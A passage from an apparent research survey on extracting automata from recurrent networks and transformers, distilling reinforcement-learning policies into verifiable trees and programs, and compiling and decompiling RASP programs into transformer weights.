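| ab | reject | reject | reject |

All four rows differ, so they represent four different states, and every further symbol leads to one of these states. The next equivalence query succeeds.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use a trained network as the teacher for L*. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can run the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the automaton from L* with a second one, built by dividing the network's state space into cells. Unlike Omlin and Giles, they begin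 with a single cell and split cells only when needed.

The program explores the two automata side by side, shortest strings first, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

- **The network and the L* automaton classify a string differently.** The program returns the string to L* as a counterexample.
- **Two strings lead to one cell but to different L* states.** Because the L* automaton is minimal, it must accept one string and reject the other after some common ending. The program adds that ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on either one, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network does treat the two strings differently, so the cell is too coarse and the program splits it.

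Suppose a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of a's. The empty string and "a" both fall in the single starting cell, but L* has put them in different states. The network accepts the empty string and rejects "a", so the program splits the cell and starts exploring again.

If the exploration finishes without a conflict, the program accepts the L* automaton. Every counterexample found along the way is a real difference between that automaton and the network, because the network itself has classified the string. Agreement between the two automata is weaker evidence because, as Weiss and colleagues note, they can match each other without matching the network.

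### Errors behind perfect scores

The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for networks trained on each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark whose automata have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random regular languages, and for 36 of them the extracted automaton recognized exactly the target language. Dividing the space in advance worked much worse on networks of this size. Even with two intervals per unit, 50 units make 2^50 cells, and after 1,000 seconds the unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states.

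The most useful results came from networks that seemed to have no faults. One was trained to recognize simple email addresses and had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, extraction revealed that it also accepted "25.net," "5x.nem" and "2hs.net," none of which contains an @ sign. Another network was trained to recognize balanced parentheses and classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. With each counterexample, the automaton built by L* handled one more level of nesting, until one counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling found neither network's errors in 400 seconds.

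Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent." The email test set came from the same generator as the training set, so it was unlikely to expose errors on other kinds of strings.

Extraction worked much less well on these faulty networks. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton for the email network, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L* treats every quirk of the network as part of the language, so a network that has learned its task badly yields a huge automaton or no usable one.

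### What "probably approximately correct" promises

Angluin also proposed answering equivalence queries by random sampling. If the network and the automaton agree on enough random strings, the automaton is "probably approximately correct." "Approximately" means that a random string exposes a disagreement with probability less than ε. "Probably" means that the test reaches this conclusion wrongly with probability at most γ. After n earlier equivalence queries, the next one needs

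(1/ε) × (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) ln 2)

strings. The number rises with n because each new query gives a bad automaton another chance to pass. With ε and γ both at 0.0005, the first query takes about 16,600 strings.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplies the strings. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) chooses each letter at random, with all letters equally likely by default, and stops after each one with a fixed probability. Real inputs rarely look like this. In the email task, there are 38 possible characters, and a valid address must end in .com, .net, or .co followed by a two-letter country code. Fewer than one random string in 800,000 has such an ending. A useless automaton that rejects every string would therefore satisfy the guarantee, because it would agree with a perfect email network on nearly all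 random strings. It would pass a test of 16,600 strings about 98% of the time.

A small ε also doesn't limit how much harm a single error can do. The network may still accept infinitely many forbidden strings, as long as their total probability is below ε.

### Checking a specification during extraction

Someone who wants to check one specification may not need an accurate automaton for the whole network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues write the specification as an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. For a network that recognizes XML documents, for instance, it might require that a closing tag eventually follow every opening tag. They then check the specification each time L* proposes an automaton:

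1. A model checker tests whether the proposed automaton accepts any string that the specification forbids. This test is exact.
2. If it finds such a string, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string too, the network has violated the specification and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the proposed automaton was wrong, and the string goes back to L* as a counterexample.
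3. If the automaton meets the specification, the program samples random strings to look for any that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. A string of this kind also goes back to L*. If none turns up, the program reports that the property holds.

A reported violation is certain, but a reported success is only probably approximately correct. The method can also run forever, because the network's language may not be regular.

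On 30 networks and 138 specifications, Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with plain random sampling and with extracting a full automaton before checking it.

| Method | Average time | Specifications with an error found | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
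| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest and needed the fewest queries. But random sampling found errors in 13 more cases, so the property-directed method must have missed at least 13 real violations. Its advantage is that it produces counterexamples short enough to interpret. One counterexample was "abcee," and in the extracted automaton "abce" formed a loop. When the researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times, the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. Of the 109 counterexamples, 81 led to similar families of errors.

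### Numerical inputs

All these methods assume a small alphabet, but many recurrent networks take numbers as input. Merrill and Tsilivis (*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, 2022) extracted faithful automata for all the Tomita languages by merging states. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2025) adapted this kind of method to real-valued inputs. Their method records a network's runs, arranges them in a tree, and merges states whose hidden vectors point in similar directions. Each transition covers a range of numbers, such as 0 to 10. On numerical versions of the Tomita languages, automata with one to four states matched the networks on every test. However, the user has to choose the ranges, and the merged automaton can accept sequences that the network rejects.

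Ranges don't help when a rule compares one input with another. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the automaton a few registers to store earlier values. For example, three registers holding the last low, the last high and the previous price are enough to recognize a price series with rising highs and rising lows. They can check exactly whether a small change to a sequence, including one that alters its length, would flip the automaton's answer. When they find such a change, they try it on the network, but the guarantee for the network remains statistical.

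### Transformers

Transformers have no hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next. Zhang, Wei and Sun's *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first simulates the transformer's dynamics as an automaton with continuous states and then applies L*. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting cells describe the simulation rather than the transformer. They apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly, using the transformer's activations just before the output layer as its state.

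Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For five of seven small languages, they recovered the target automaton in all three runs. The transformers failed to learn parity, the odd-or-even task. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and their accuracy at the end of the long strings was 46%. The extraction still returned the perfect two-state automaton in two of three runs, because it searches short strings first and the transformer was right on those. Verifying that automaton would prove something about parity but very little about the transformer, which the extracted automata matched only about half the time at the end of the long strings.

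Language models assign probabilities to strings, so recent work extracts automata with numbers on their transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) examines a GPT-2-style transformer that plans sequences of operations for making a part and scored 100% on its test set. It converts the model into a Markov chain, in which the numbers are probabilities. A model checker can then calculate, for instance, how much probability the model gives to unlikely steps. These steps matter if the system samples from the model, because it will eventually choose one, which it would never do if it always took the most likely step.

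*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes a more general conversion for one-layer transformers. It rewrites attention as a recurrent network that keeps running totals. This is exact for any single position, but the totals depend on the current token, so they must be recomputed from the first token at each new position. The method then builds a table much like the one in L*, with a row for each beginning, a column for each ending, and the model's numerical output in each entry. If the table has rank d, an automaton with d states can reproduce the function exactly, and a lower-rank approximation gives a smaller, approximate automaton. The table must include every string up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, it would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

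## Can a learned control policy be distilled into a tree or program and proved safe?

A policy is a rule for choosing an action at each step, such as a steering angle, based on the state of a system, such as a car's position and speed. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a policy by trial and error, using a reward that scores the results of its actions. The learned policy is usually a neural network.

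A policy's actions affect which states it meets next, so a safety specification often covers a whole run, for example that a car never leaves the road. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks of a single decision from checks of a whole run. A single-decision check might test whether a robot ever chooses "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead, and a standard network verifier can do this. But a robot whose policy passes every single-decision check can still crash, because small errors build up over a run. Checking a whole run also requires the system's dynamics, a mathematical description of how each action changes the state, and the verifier has to follow the policy and the system together through many steps.

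The main reason to distill a policy into a tree or short program is that it is easier to follow through many steps than a network is.

### Why matching most actions is not enough

The simplest method is a form of imitation learning called behavior cloning, which runs the network, records each state with the action the network chose, and fits a tree to these pairs. But the tree will sometimes make mistakes, and these can lead to states that the network would never have reached, for which the tree has no training examples. An older algorithm called DAgger runs the tree, records the action the network would have chosen in each state the tree reached, and refits the tree with these examples added. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that DAgger produced better policies than behavior cloning.

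DAgger still counts every disagreement with the network equally, although some reduce the reward far more than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example that amounts to the following. A corridor extends nine steps to either side of the start. A door one step before the left end leads to a reward of 30, the right end gives 29.5, and the left end gives nothing. The best policy walks left and takes the door. Always walking left agrees with that policy everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while always walking right disagrees with it almost everywhere and earns 29.5.

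### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, uses the network's estimates of future reward as well as its actions. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. V(s) is the total if the network chooses this action too. VIPER gives each state a weight equal to the cost of the worst possible action there:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

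Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the pole is nearly upright, a push to the left might lead to a future reward of 100 and a push to the right to 99, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about to fall, the two values might be 100 and 3, and the weight is 97. The algorithm then runs like this:

1. Run the network for several episodes and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the dataset.
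3. Draw a training set from the dataset, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
5. Run the new tree for several episodes, then go back to step 2 with the states it reached.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation.

In the worst case, the existing bound on the reward DAgger loses grows with the square of the episode's length, because one bad action can forfeit all later reward. Bastani and colleagues proved a bound for the weighted method that grows only in proportion to the length, as long as the weighted training error stays small. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, because their training loss isn't convex, so the weighting in VIPER is a heuristic.

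Distilling the policy into a tree worked well on the Atari game Pong. The original network played from the screen image, while the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, out of a maximum of 21.

| Score | VIPER nodes | DAgger nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues then measured how far the seven numbers describing a state could change before the tree chose a different action. Each leaf covers a box of states, so this distance is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. Computing it took under 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth, even though it only had to find the distance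 to within 0.1.

Reluplex checked a separate network, which Bastani and colleagues had trained on the seven numbers, so these times don't compare a tree with the network it came from. Kohler and colleagues also point out that running times are hard to compare between tools for trees and tools for networks because the software is so different. Network verifiers have also improved a great deal since 2018.

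### A proof that the paddle never misses

Bastani and colleagues could check only robustness for Atari Pong, because they had no model of the game's dynamics. To prove something about whole games, they built a simpler version in which a ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. They trained a network that survived the maximum 250 steps in every test, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

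The specification was that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. A solver can't check an endless game step by step, so Bastani and colleagues used a property that covers only 40 steps: whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it is back there within 40 steps. The slowest ball they allowed moves one unit vertically per step, so 40 steps give it time to go down and up again. If this property always holds, it applies again after each return, so the game never ends.

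Each leaf of the tree gives one action, and the ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces. The 40 steps therefore reduce to linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or." Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 to search these for a starting state from which the ball does not come back.

Although the policy had a perfect test score, Z3 found a failure. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

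Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found two repairs. They could add a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the problem states, or lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. With either change, Z3 proved that no counterexamples remained. Each solver run took under 5 seconds.

The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the extraction introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other counterexamples. Someone who needs a player that never loses can use the repaired tree. The proof doesn't transfer to the network, because nobody has bounded the difference between the two.

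The results for balancing a pole were weaker. A tree with a single question kept the pole up in every test. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first 10 steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its target after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, since a policy can earn full reward without settling. So they extracted a new tree from a controller computed from the equations of motion, and proved that it was stable in a small region around the upright position.

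### Policies written as short programs

A tree like the Pong player picks from a few fixed actions, but steering a car requires a continuous range of actions. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) distilled a network that drove in a racing simulator into programs that compute their actions. A person first supplies a sketch, a grammar for the kind of program to look for. Here the sketch allowed if-then choices among PID controllers, which are standard controllers that add three terms based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change.

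The search starts from a program that behaves roughly like the network. It tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants, and keeps the one whose actions best match the network's on a set of recorded driving histories. It then drives a lap with this program, records what the network would have done at each point, and adds these examples to the set, much as DAgger does. Without the sketch, or without the added examples, the search found no program that could finish a lap within its 12-hour limit.

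One resulting program controls acceleration using only 2 of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and for 0.40 otherwise:

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − speed now) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − speed now)

A reader can bound the program's output by hand. The three terms are at most about 1.75, 0.02 and 48.79, so the output never exceeds about 50.6. Verma and colleagues used an automatic proof to get a slightly looser limit of 53.03. They also proved that the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings.

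These proofs are easy partly because the properties are modest. The simulator already cuts off extreme commands, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge, and neither property guarantees that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the road.

The programs were slower than the network. A lap took 61.6 seconds instead of 54.3 on one track, and 159 seconds instead of 110 on a harder one. But the programs steered more smoothly, and they finished on four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four. The network was useful for finding the programs. A program found by a search with no network to imitate took over two minutes per lap on the easier track and failed on the harder one.

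### Keeping the network behind a verified guard

Proving a finished policy safe doesn't prevent accidents during training. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with REVEL, which pairs the network with a simple program called a shield. REVEL also needs an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the shield's actions never lead out of.

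Before each action, REVEL calculates every state that could follow from the network's proposed action. If all of them lie in the invariant, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield acts instead. The combined policy is therefore safe whatever the network does, so the network itself does not need to be verified. The leading verifiers of the time failed to verify any of the networks from these tasks within half an hour.

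A very cautious shield would hinder learning, so REVEL improves the shield during training. It trains the network for a while, extracts a new shield that imitates the combined policy, and accepts only shields that it can prove safe. The shields are linear formulas, each for its own region of the state space. Extraction gives the network a backup, whereas Bastani and colleagues used it to replace the network.

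Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on 10 control tasks. Two standard learning methods each broke the safety rules during training on eight of the tasks, while REVEL's proofs ruled out violations. REVEL roughly matched or outperformed the more conventional of the two methods on seven tasks. However, outside two easy tasks, it spent an average of 87% of its time building shields, and its proofs relied on worst-case models of each task's dynamics, which Anderson and colleagues wrote by hand.

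### How much performance a small program loses

Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and much smaller networks. On classic control tasks such as pole balancing, the distilled policies almost always matched the original networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they scored lower than the originals on average. The type of policy with the best balance of score and simplicity varied by task. It was a tree on Pong and a small network on a lunar landing task.

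*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports a similar pattern for trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows some of its results.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Network reward | Tree reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
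| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost 44% of the network's reward on the half-cheetah, a running robot, and 54% on the walker. An earlier VIPER tree lost 4% on the half-cheetah, but it had 9,757 nodes, and the network it imitated scored less than half as much as the one used here. Neither paper proved anything about these larger trees.

Ringer and Tokic also pruned their trees. Their preferred method removes the branches that the policy uses least, and undoes a cut if the average reward falls too far. On the pole task, six leaves were enough to maintain performance. But such pruning could be unsafe, because a branch that the policy rarely uses may be the one that handles an emergency, and removing it might hardly change the average reward.

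*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) automates distillation with a transformer that takes examples of a policy network's actions in various states and produces a compact symbolic policy. The symbolic policy's score is the share of its actions that match the network's, which treats all mistakes alike, as DAgger does.

### Using counterexamples to retrain

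Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of repair. It starts with trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, so there is no original network to copy.

The verifier starts with a box containing all possible starting states. The tree's tests divide the box into smaller boxes, each with a single action, and the verifier calculates where each box could be one step later. It repeats this for up to 200 steps, rounding outward whenever it can't calculate a shape exactly. If no box touches an unsafe state, the policy is safe for those steps. If one does, the policy may be unsafe, or the rounding may have caused a false alarm.

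VESPA traces each apparent failure back to earlier states, from which the policy may still be able to recover. It then retrains the tree, starting half of the practice episodes from those states, and verifies it again. In the mountain car task, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs on this task, VESPA turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps.

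Pole balancing was harder. Retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, far more than the 10 steps in VIPER's proof but less than half of the 200-step target. The verifier could not prove any of the tested policies with near-maximal reward safe for all 200 steps, and it proved one of them safe for only 27. Some of these policies may be safe, but a high average reward did not predict how many steps the verifier could prove safe.

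### Policies that language models write

Language models can now write control programs directly. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), they improved simple starting programs for 27 control tasks, using the results of test runs as feedback. Under the standard procedure, the best set of programs, written by Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. GLM-5.3 reached 0.746 with a much longer search that ran the procedure five times and kept the most promising program for each task. Policy networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 0.656, but they were small and had limited training, so larger ones might have done better. Claude Opus 5's programs took 23 hours to build, compared with 5.1 hours for the networks, but they then ran faster on an ordinary processor than the networks did on a graphics card.

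Zheng and colleagues call this distillation because the programs draw on the language model's general knowledge. Their method does not extract a program from a policy network, so the program has no original policy to be faithful to. They judged the programs by test runs, the same kind of evidence that failed to reveal the fault in the Pong tree.

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, used a language model to write 174 Python programs that control the rolling of hot steel slabs. A mill rolls each slab thinner over several passes, and the program sets how much to take off at each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The Z3 solver proved that none of the programs ever rolls the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the permitted reduction or sets a negative one. The full set of checks took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

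The best program passed all three proofs but failed on 5 of 42 unusual jobs. In one, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm. It reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove, 0.000015 mm over the limit for one pass. The program therefore skipped its finishing step and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The mill does not carry out reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness stayed the same, and the program repeated the command until time ran out.

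A program that does nothing satisfies all three safety properties. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more line in the specification, requiring a real reduction whenever one is possible, would have exposed the fault. The properties also covered only the program's commands, not their physical effects. In 81 ordinary test cases, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, and a simple hand-written program did so 4 times.

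The checking tool also had bugs. One led it to "prove" a further property for 63 programs because it checked a constant instead of the value each program calculates. These included the best program, which violates that property. A proof about an extracted program therefore depends on the tool that translates the program into logic, so that tool needs testing too.

### What the proofs depend on

In most of this work, the policy receives a short list of meaningful numbers, such as the position of a ball. On a real robot, another system, often an unverified neural network, must estimate these numbers from camera images. If it gets the ball's position wrong, the proof about the policy no longer applies. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable because most verification tasks need a model of the dynamics in terms of such numbers anyway.

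In *Pixel Code Policy* (2026), a coding agent writes programs that work directly from camera images, using tools such as image templates and color thresholds, for tasks that include folding clothes. Readable policies therefore no longer require symbolic inputs. Proving them safe would still require a precise account of which images can occur in which situations, and nobody has such an account for tasks like folding a shirt.

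The dynamics pose a similar problem. Toy Pong has exact equations because its designers wrote them. For physical systems, Bastani and colleagues used approximations that they didn't fully account for in the proof. Anderson and colleagues used worst-case bounds, which keep the proof valid if the bounds are right. But Marzari and colleagues note that with such bounds, the overestimate of where a system could go tends to grow with every step, until it is too loose to prove anything. Most of the tools in their survey check only single decisions.

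The tasks are also small. In the whole-run proofs for trees by Bastani and colleagues and by König and colleagues, the state consists of two to five numbers. The version of Atari's Seaquest that Kohler and colleagues used describes the state with 180 numbers, and none of their distilled policies could solve it, so there was no successful policy to verify.

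## How is a program compiled into a transformer, and can the compilation be reversed?

Researchers who extract a program from a trained network usually have no known correct program to compare it with. They may know which task the network performs, but not the steps it uses. A compiler calculates the weights of a network that runs a human-written program, so researchers can check whether an extraction method recovers the original program. Most of this work uses transformers.

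### How a transformer computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or single letters, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. At first, these numbers encode the token and its position. Each layer uses the numbers to compute a result and adds it to them, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. Researchers call this list the residual stream.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has one or more heads, and each head computes three things at every position: a query, a key and a value. The score for a pair of positions is high if the query at position i fits the key at position j. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

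weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

Position i then receives the weighted average of all the values. Attention layers alternate with feedforward layers, which are small networks that process each position separately.

### Counting the letters of "hello"

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's layers. Every RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello," the built-in variable "tokens" is [h, e, l, l, o] and "indices" is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

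Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a feedforward layer does. For example, if indices is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4], then indices + 1 gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. "Select" compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, much as attention scores do. "Aggregate" then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected.

To count how often each letter occurs, a program first selects all pairs of positions that hold the same letter:

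| Letter | h | e | l | l | o | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row totals, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, are the number of times each letter occurs. RASP computes these totals with an operation called selector_width, but an attention head can only average. The solution is to put a marker at the start of the input and have every position select it too. The head then averages a variable that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. The letter h selects itself and the marker, so its average is 1/2. Each l selects both l's and the marker, so its average is 1/3. If a letter occurs n times, the average is 1/(n + 1), which a single feedforward layer can convert into n.

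RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A person must also know how to solve a task to write a RASP program for it. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, or in any other programming language.

### From RASP to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights in six steps:

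1. Draw the program as a graph in which each operation is a node.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. There are finitely many, because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length.
3. Translate each operation separately. Elementwise operations become feedforward blocks, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on.
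5. Give every variable its own part of the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the counting program, for example, each letter can have its own slot in the residual stream, set to 1 at positions that hold that letter and 0 elsewhere. The compiler can choose weights that give matching letters a score of, say, 20 and all other pairs a score of 0. After softmax, a position with a different letter gets about two billionths of the weight of a matching one, so the head takes an almost exact average over the matching positions.

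The resulting networks are easy to inspect. For example, one program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are x's. Its compiled transformer keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the token is an x, and one records the fraction.

Because the steps inside a compiled network are known, researchers can compare an interpretability tool's explanation of the network with the source program, and so test the explanation's causal faithfulness as well as its fidelity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two benchmarks of this kind, one with 121 RASP programs and another with 86 programs and somewhat more realistic weights.

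Tracr's transformers are simpler than current language models and leave out layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists other common components that break Tracr's assumptions. Newer compilers work around these limitations. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) cites two projects that compiled a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an existing language model. A proof about such a processor would not apply to the rest of the model.

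### Training a network to decompile

A programmer who knows Tracr's conventions could write a tool that reverses them, but it would work only on Tracr's output. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, therefore trained a decompiler on examples, hoping the approach would extend to other networks. Baker generated about 900,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer with 774 million parameters to predict each program from its compiled weights. On new programs, the model predicted 73% of tokens correctly, but it got fewer than 1 in 200 programs entirely right. It often missed elementwise operations that Tracr had merged into a single feedforward layer.

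*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) reports more success with about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. Its decompiler takes each weight matrix as one input token and writes the program piece by piece, using a design borrowed from speech recognition. On 1,000 new programs, 91% of its outputs compiled, 73% computed the same function as the source program, and 26% were identical to it.

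Some of that 73% may have been easier to match than it sounds. When Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their random programs on 1,000 inputs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset. Baker noticed that random programs often give the same output for every input, and a decompiler can match such a program without finding its steps.

Other mismatches are harmless. In one case, the source program took the absolute value of a number, while the decompiled program replaced negative numbers with zero. The number was a count and could never be negative, so the two programs gave the same output on every valid input.

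The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, which would make the method impractical for large models. Its output is also not always easy to read. Thurnherr and Riesen say it can take a person several minutes to understand even these short programs.

### Why compiled weights are easier to read

Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Ordinary training produces dense weights, and a trained network often stores more features than its residual stream has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. There is no reason to expect a decompiler that learned to recognize Tracr's patterns to work on such a network.

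Lindner and colleagues made compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped variables that the program didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition. Compression can also change what the network computes. Baker halved the size of the residual stream and trained the compressed networks to match each layer's output, but they gave the same answers as the originals only about 70% of the time. Training them to match the final output as well raised agreement to about 98%.

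In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model, to write the weights of a small feedforward network that plays the video game Breakout. Without running any code, Astra produced a network that played well, with only about 4% of its weights different from zero. Astra and another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then separately translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both programs also showed that the network tracks the ball's direction, predicts the column where it will land, and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

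Networks trained by reinforcement learning were much harder to read. Nearly all their weights are nonzero, and most are small. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights. It found where objects appear on the board, which a simple heat map of the first layer also shows, but it missed most of the rules. In a Whac-A-Mole game, it located all nine holes but wrongly concluded that the player hits a mole by stepping on it, rather than by using the "do nothing" action. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models could use Python to analyze the Breakout weights but had no tools for the new games.

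Compilation also needs a program to start from. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task with no known simple program. Its networks classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with 82% for a method that compares each image with the average image of each digit, and 97% for an ordinarily trained network. Decompiling an ordinarily trained transformer takes different methods, such as the one in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026).

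### Transformers that convert into code

Another option is to restrict a transformer before training, so that whatever it learns corresponds to a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, impose three main restrictions:

- Every variable has its own part of the residual stream, as in Tracr, and each component reads only a few specific variables.
- An attention head learns a table that pairs each query value with exactly one key value. It then copies a value from the nearest position that matches. Some heads count the matches instead.
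- A feedforward layer reads two variables and works as a lookup table. If each variable has 8 possible values, the table has 64 entries.

Ordinary training adjusts weights by small amounts, but a choice such as which variable to read is all-or-nothing. Training therefore starts with mixtures. For example, a head might at first read 60% of one variable and 40% of another. One option in each mixture gradually comes to dominate. The software then keeps only the top option for each choice and writes the result as Python code.

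On seven small tasks with inputs of at most 16 symbols, the method found programs with over 99% accuracy for five, including sorting and reversing a string. Accuracy was 98.4% on a sixth and 75.7% on the seventh, listing symbols in order of frequency. At finding names in news stories, a Transformer Program scored 76.1 and a standard transformer 70.5, on a scale that penalizes both missed names and false alarms. But standard transformers did better on most of the small tasks, and the gap grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because for many tasks they could hand-write a perfect program that training failed to find.

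The learned programs also don't look much like ones a person would write. A person can write a sorting program with two layers of one head each, which counts how many tokens are smaller than each token and moves that token to the corresponding position. One learned sorting program has about 300 lines and relies on many small clues. For example, one head checks whether the input contains a 1 and, if so, makes 1 a more likely output near the beginning.

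### Errors in programs with high scores

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retested the approach on nine tasks. Earlier studies had scored each output token separately, so an answer with one wrong digit still earned most of the credit. Lee and colleagues also counted how many answers were entirely correct, then changed the training data and settings to fix some of the errors. The table shows the best results for six tasks.

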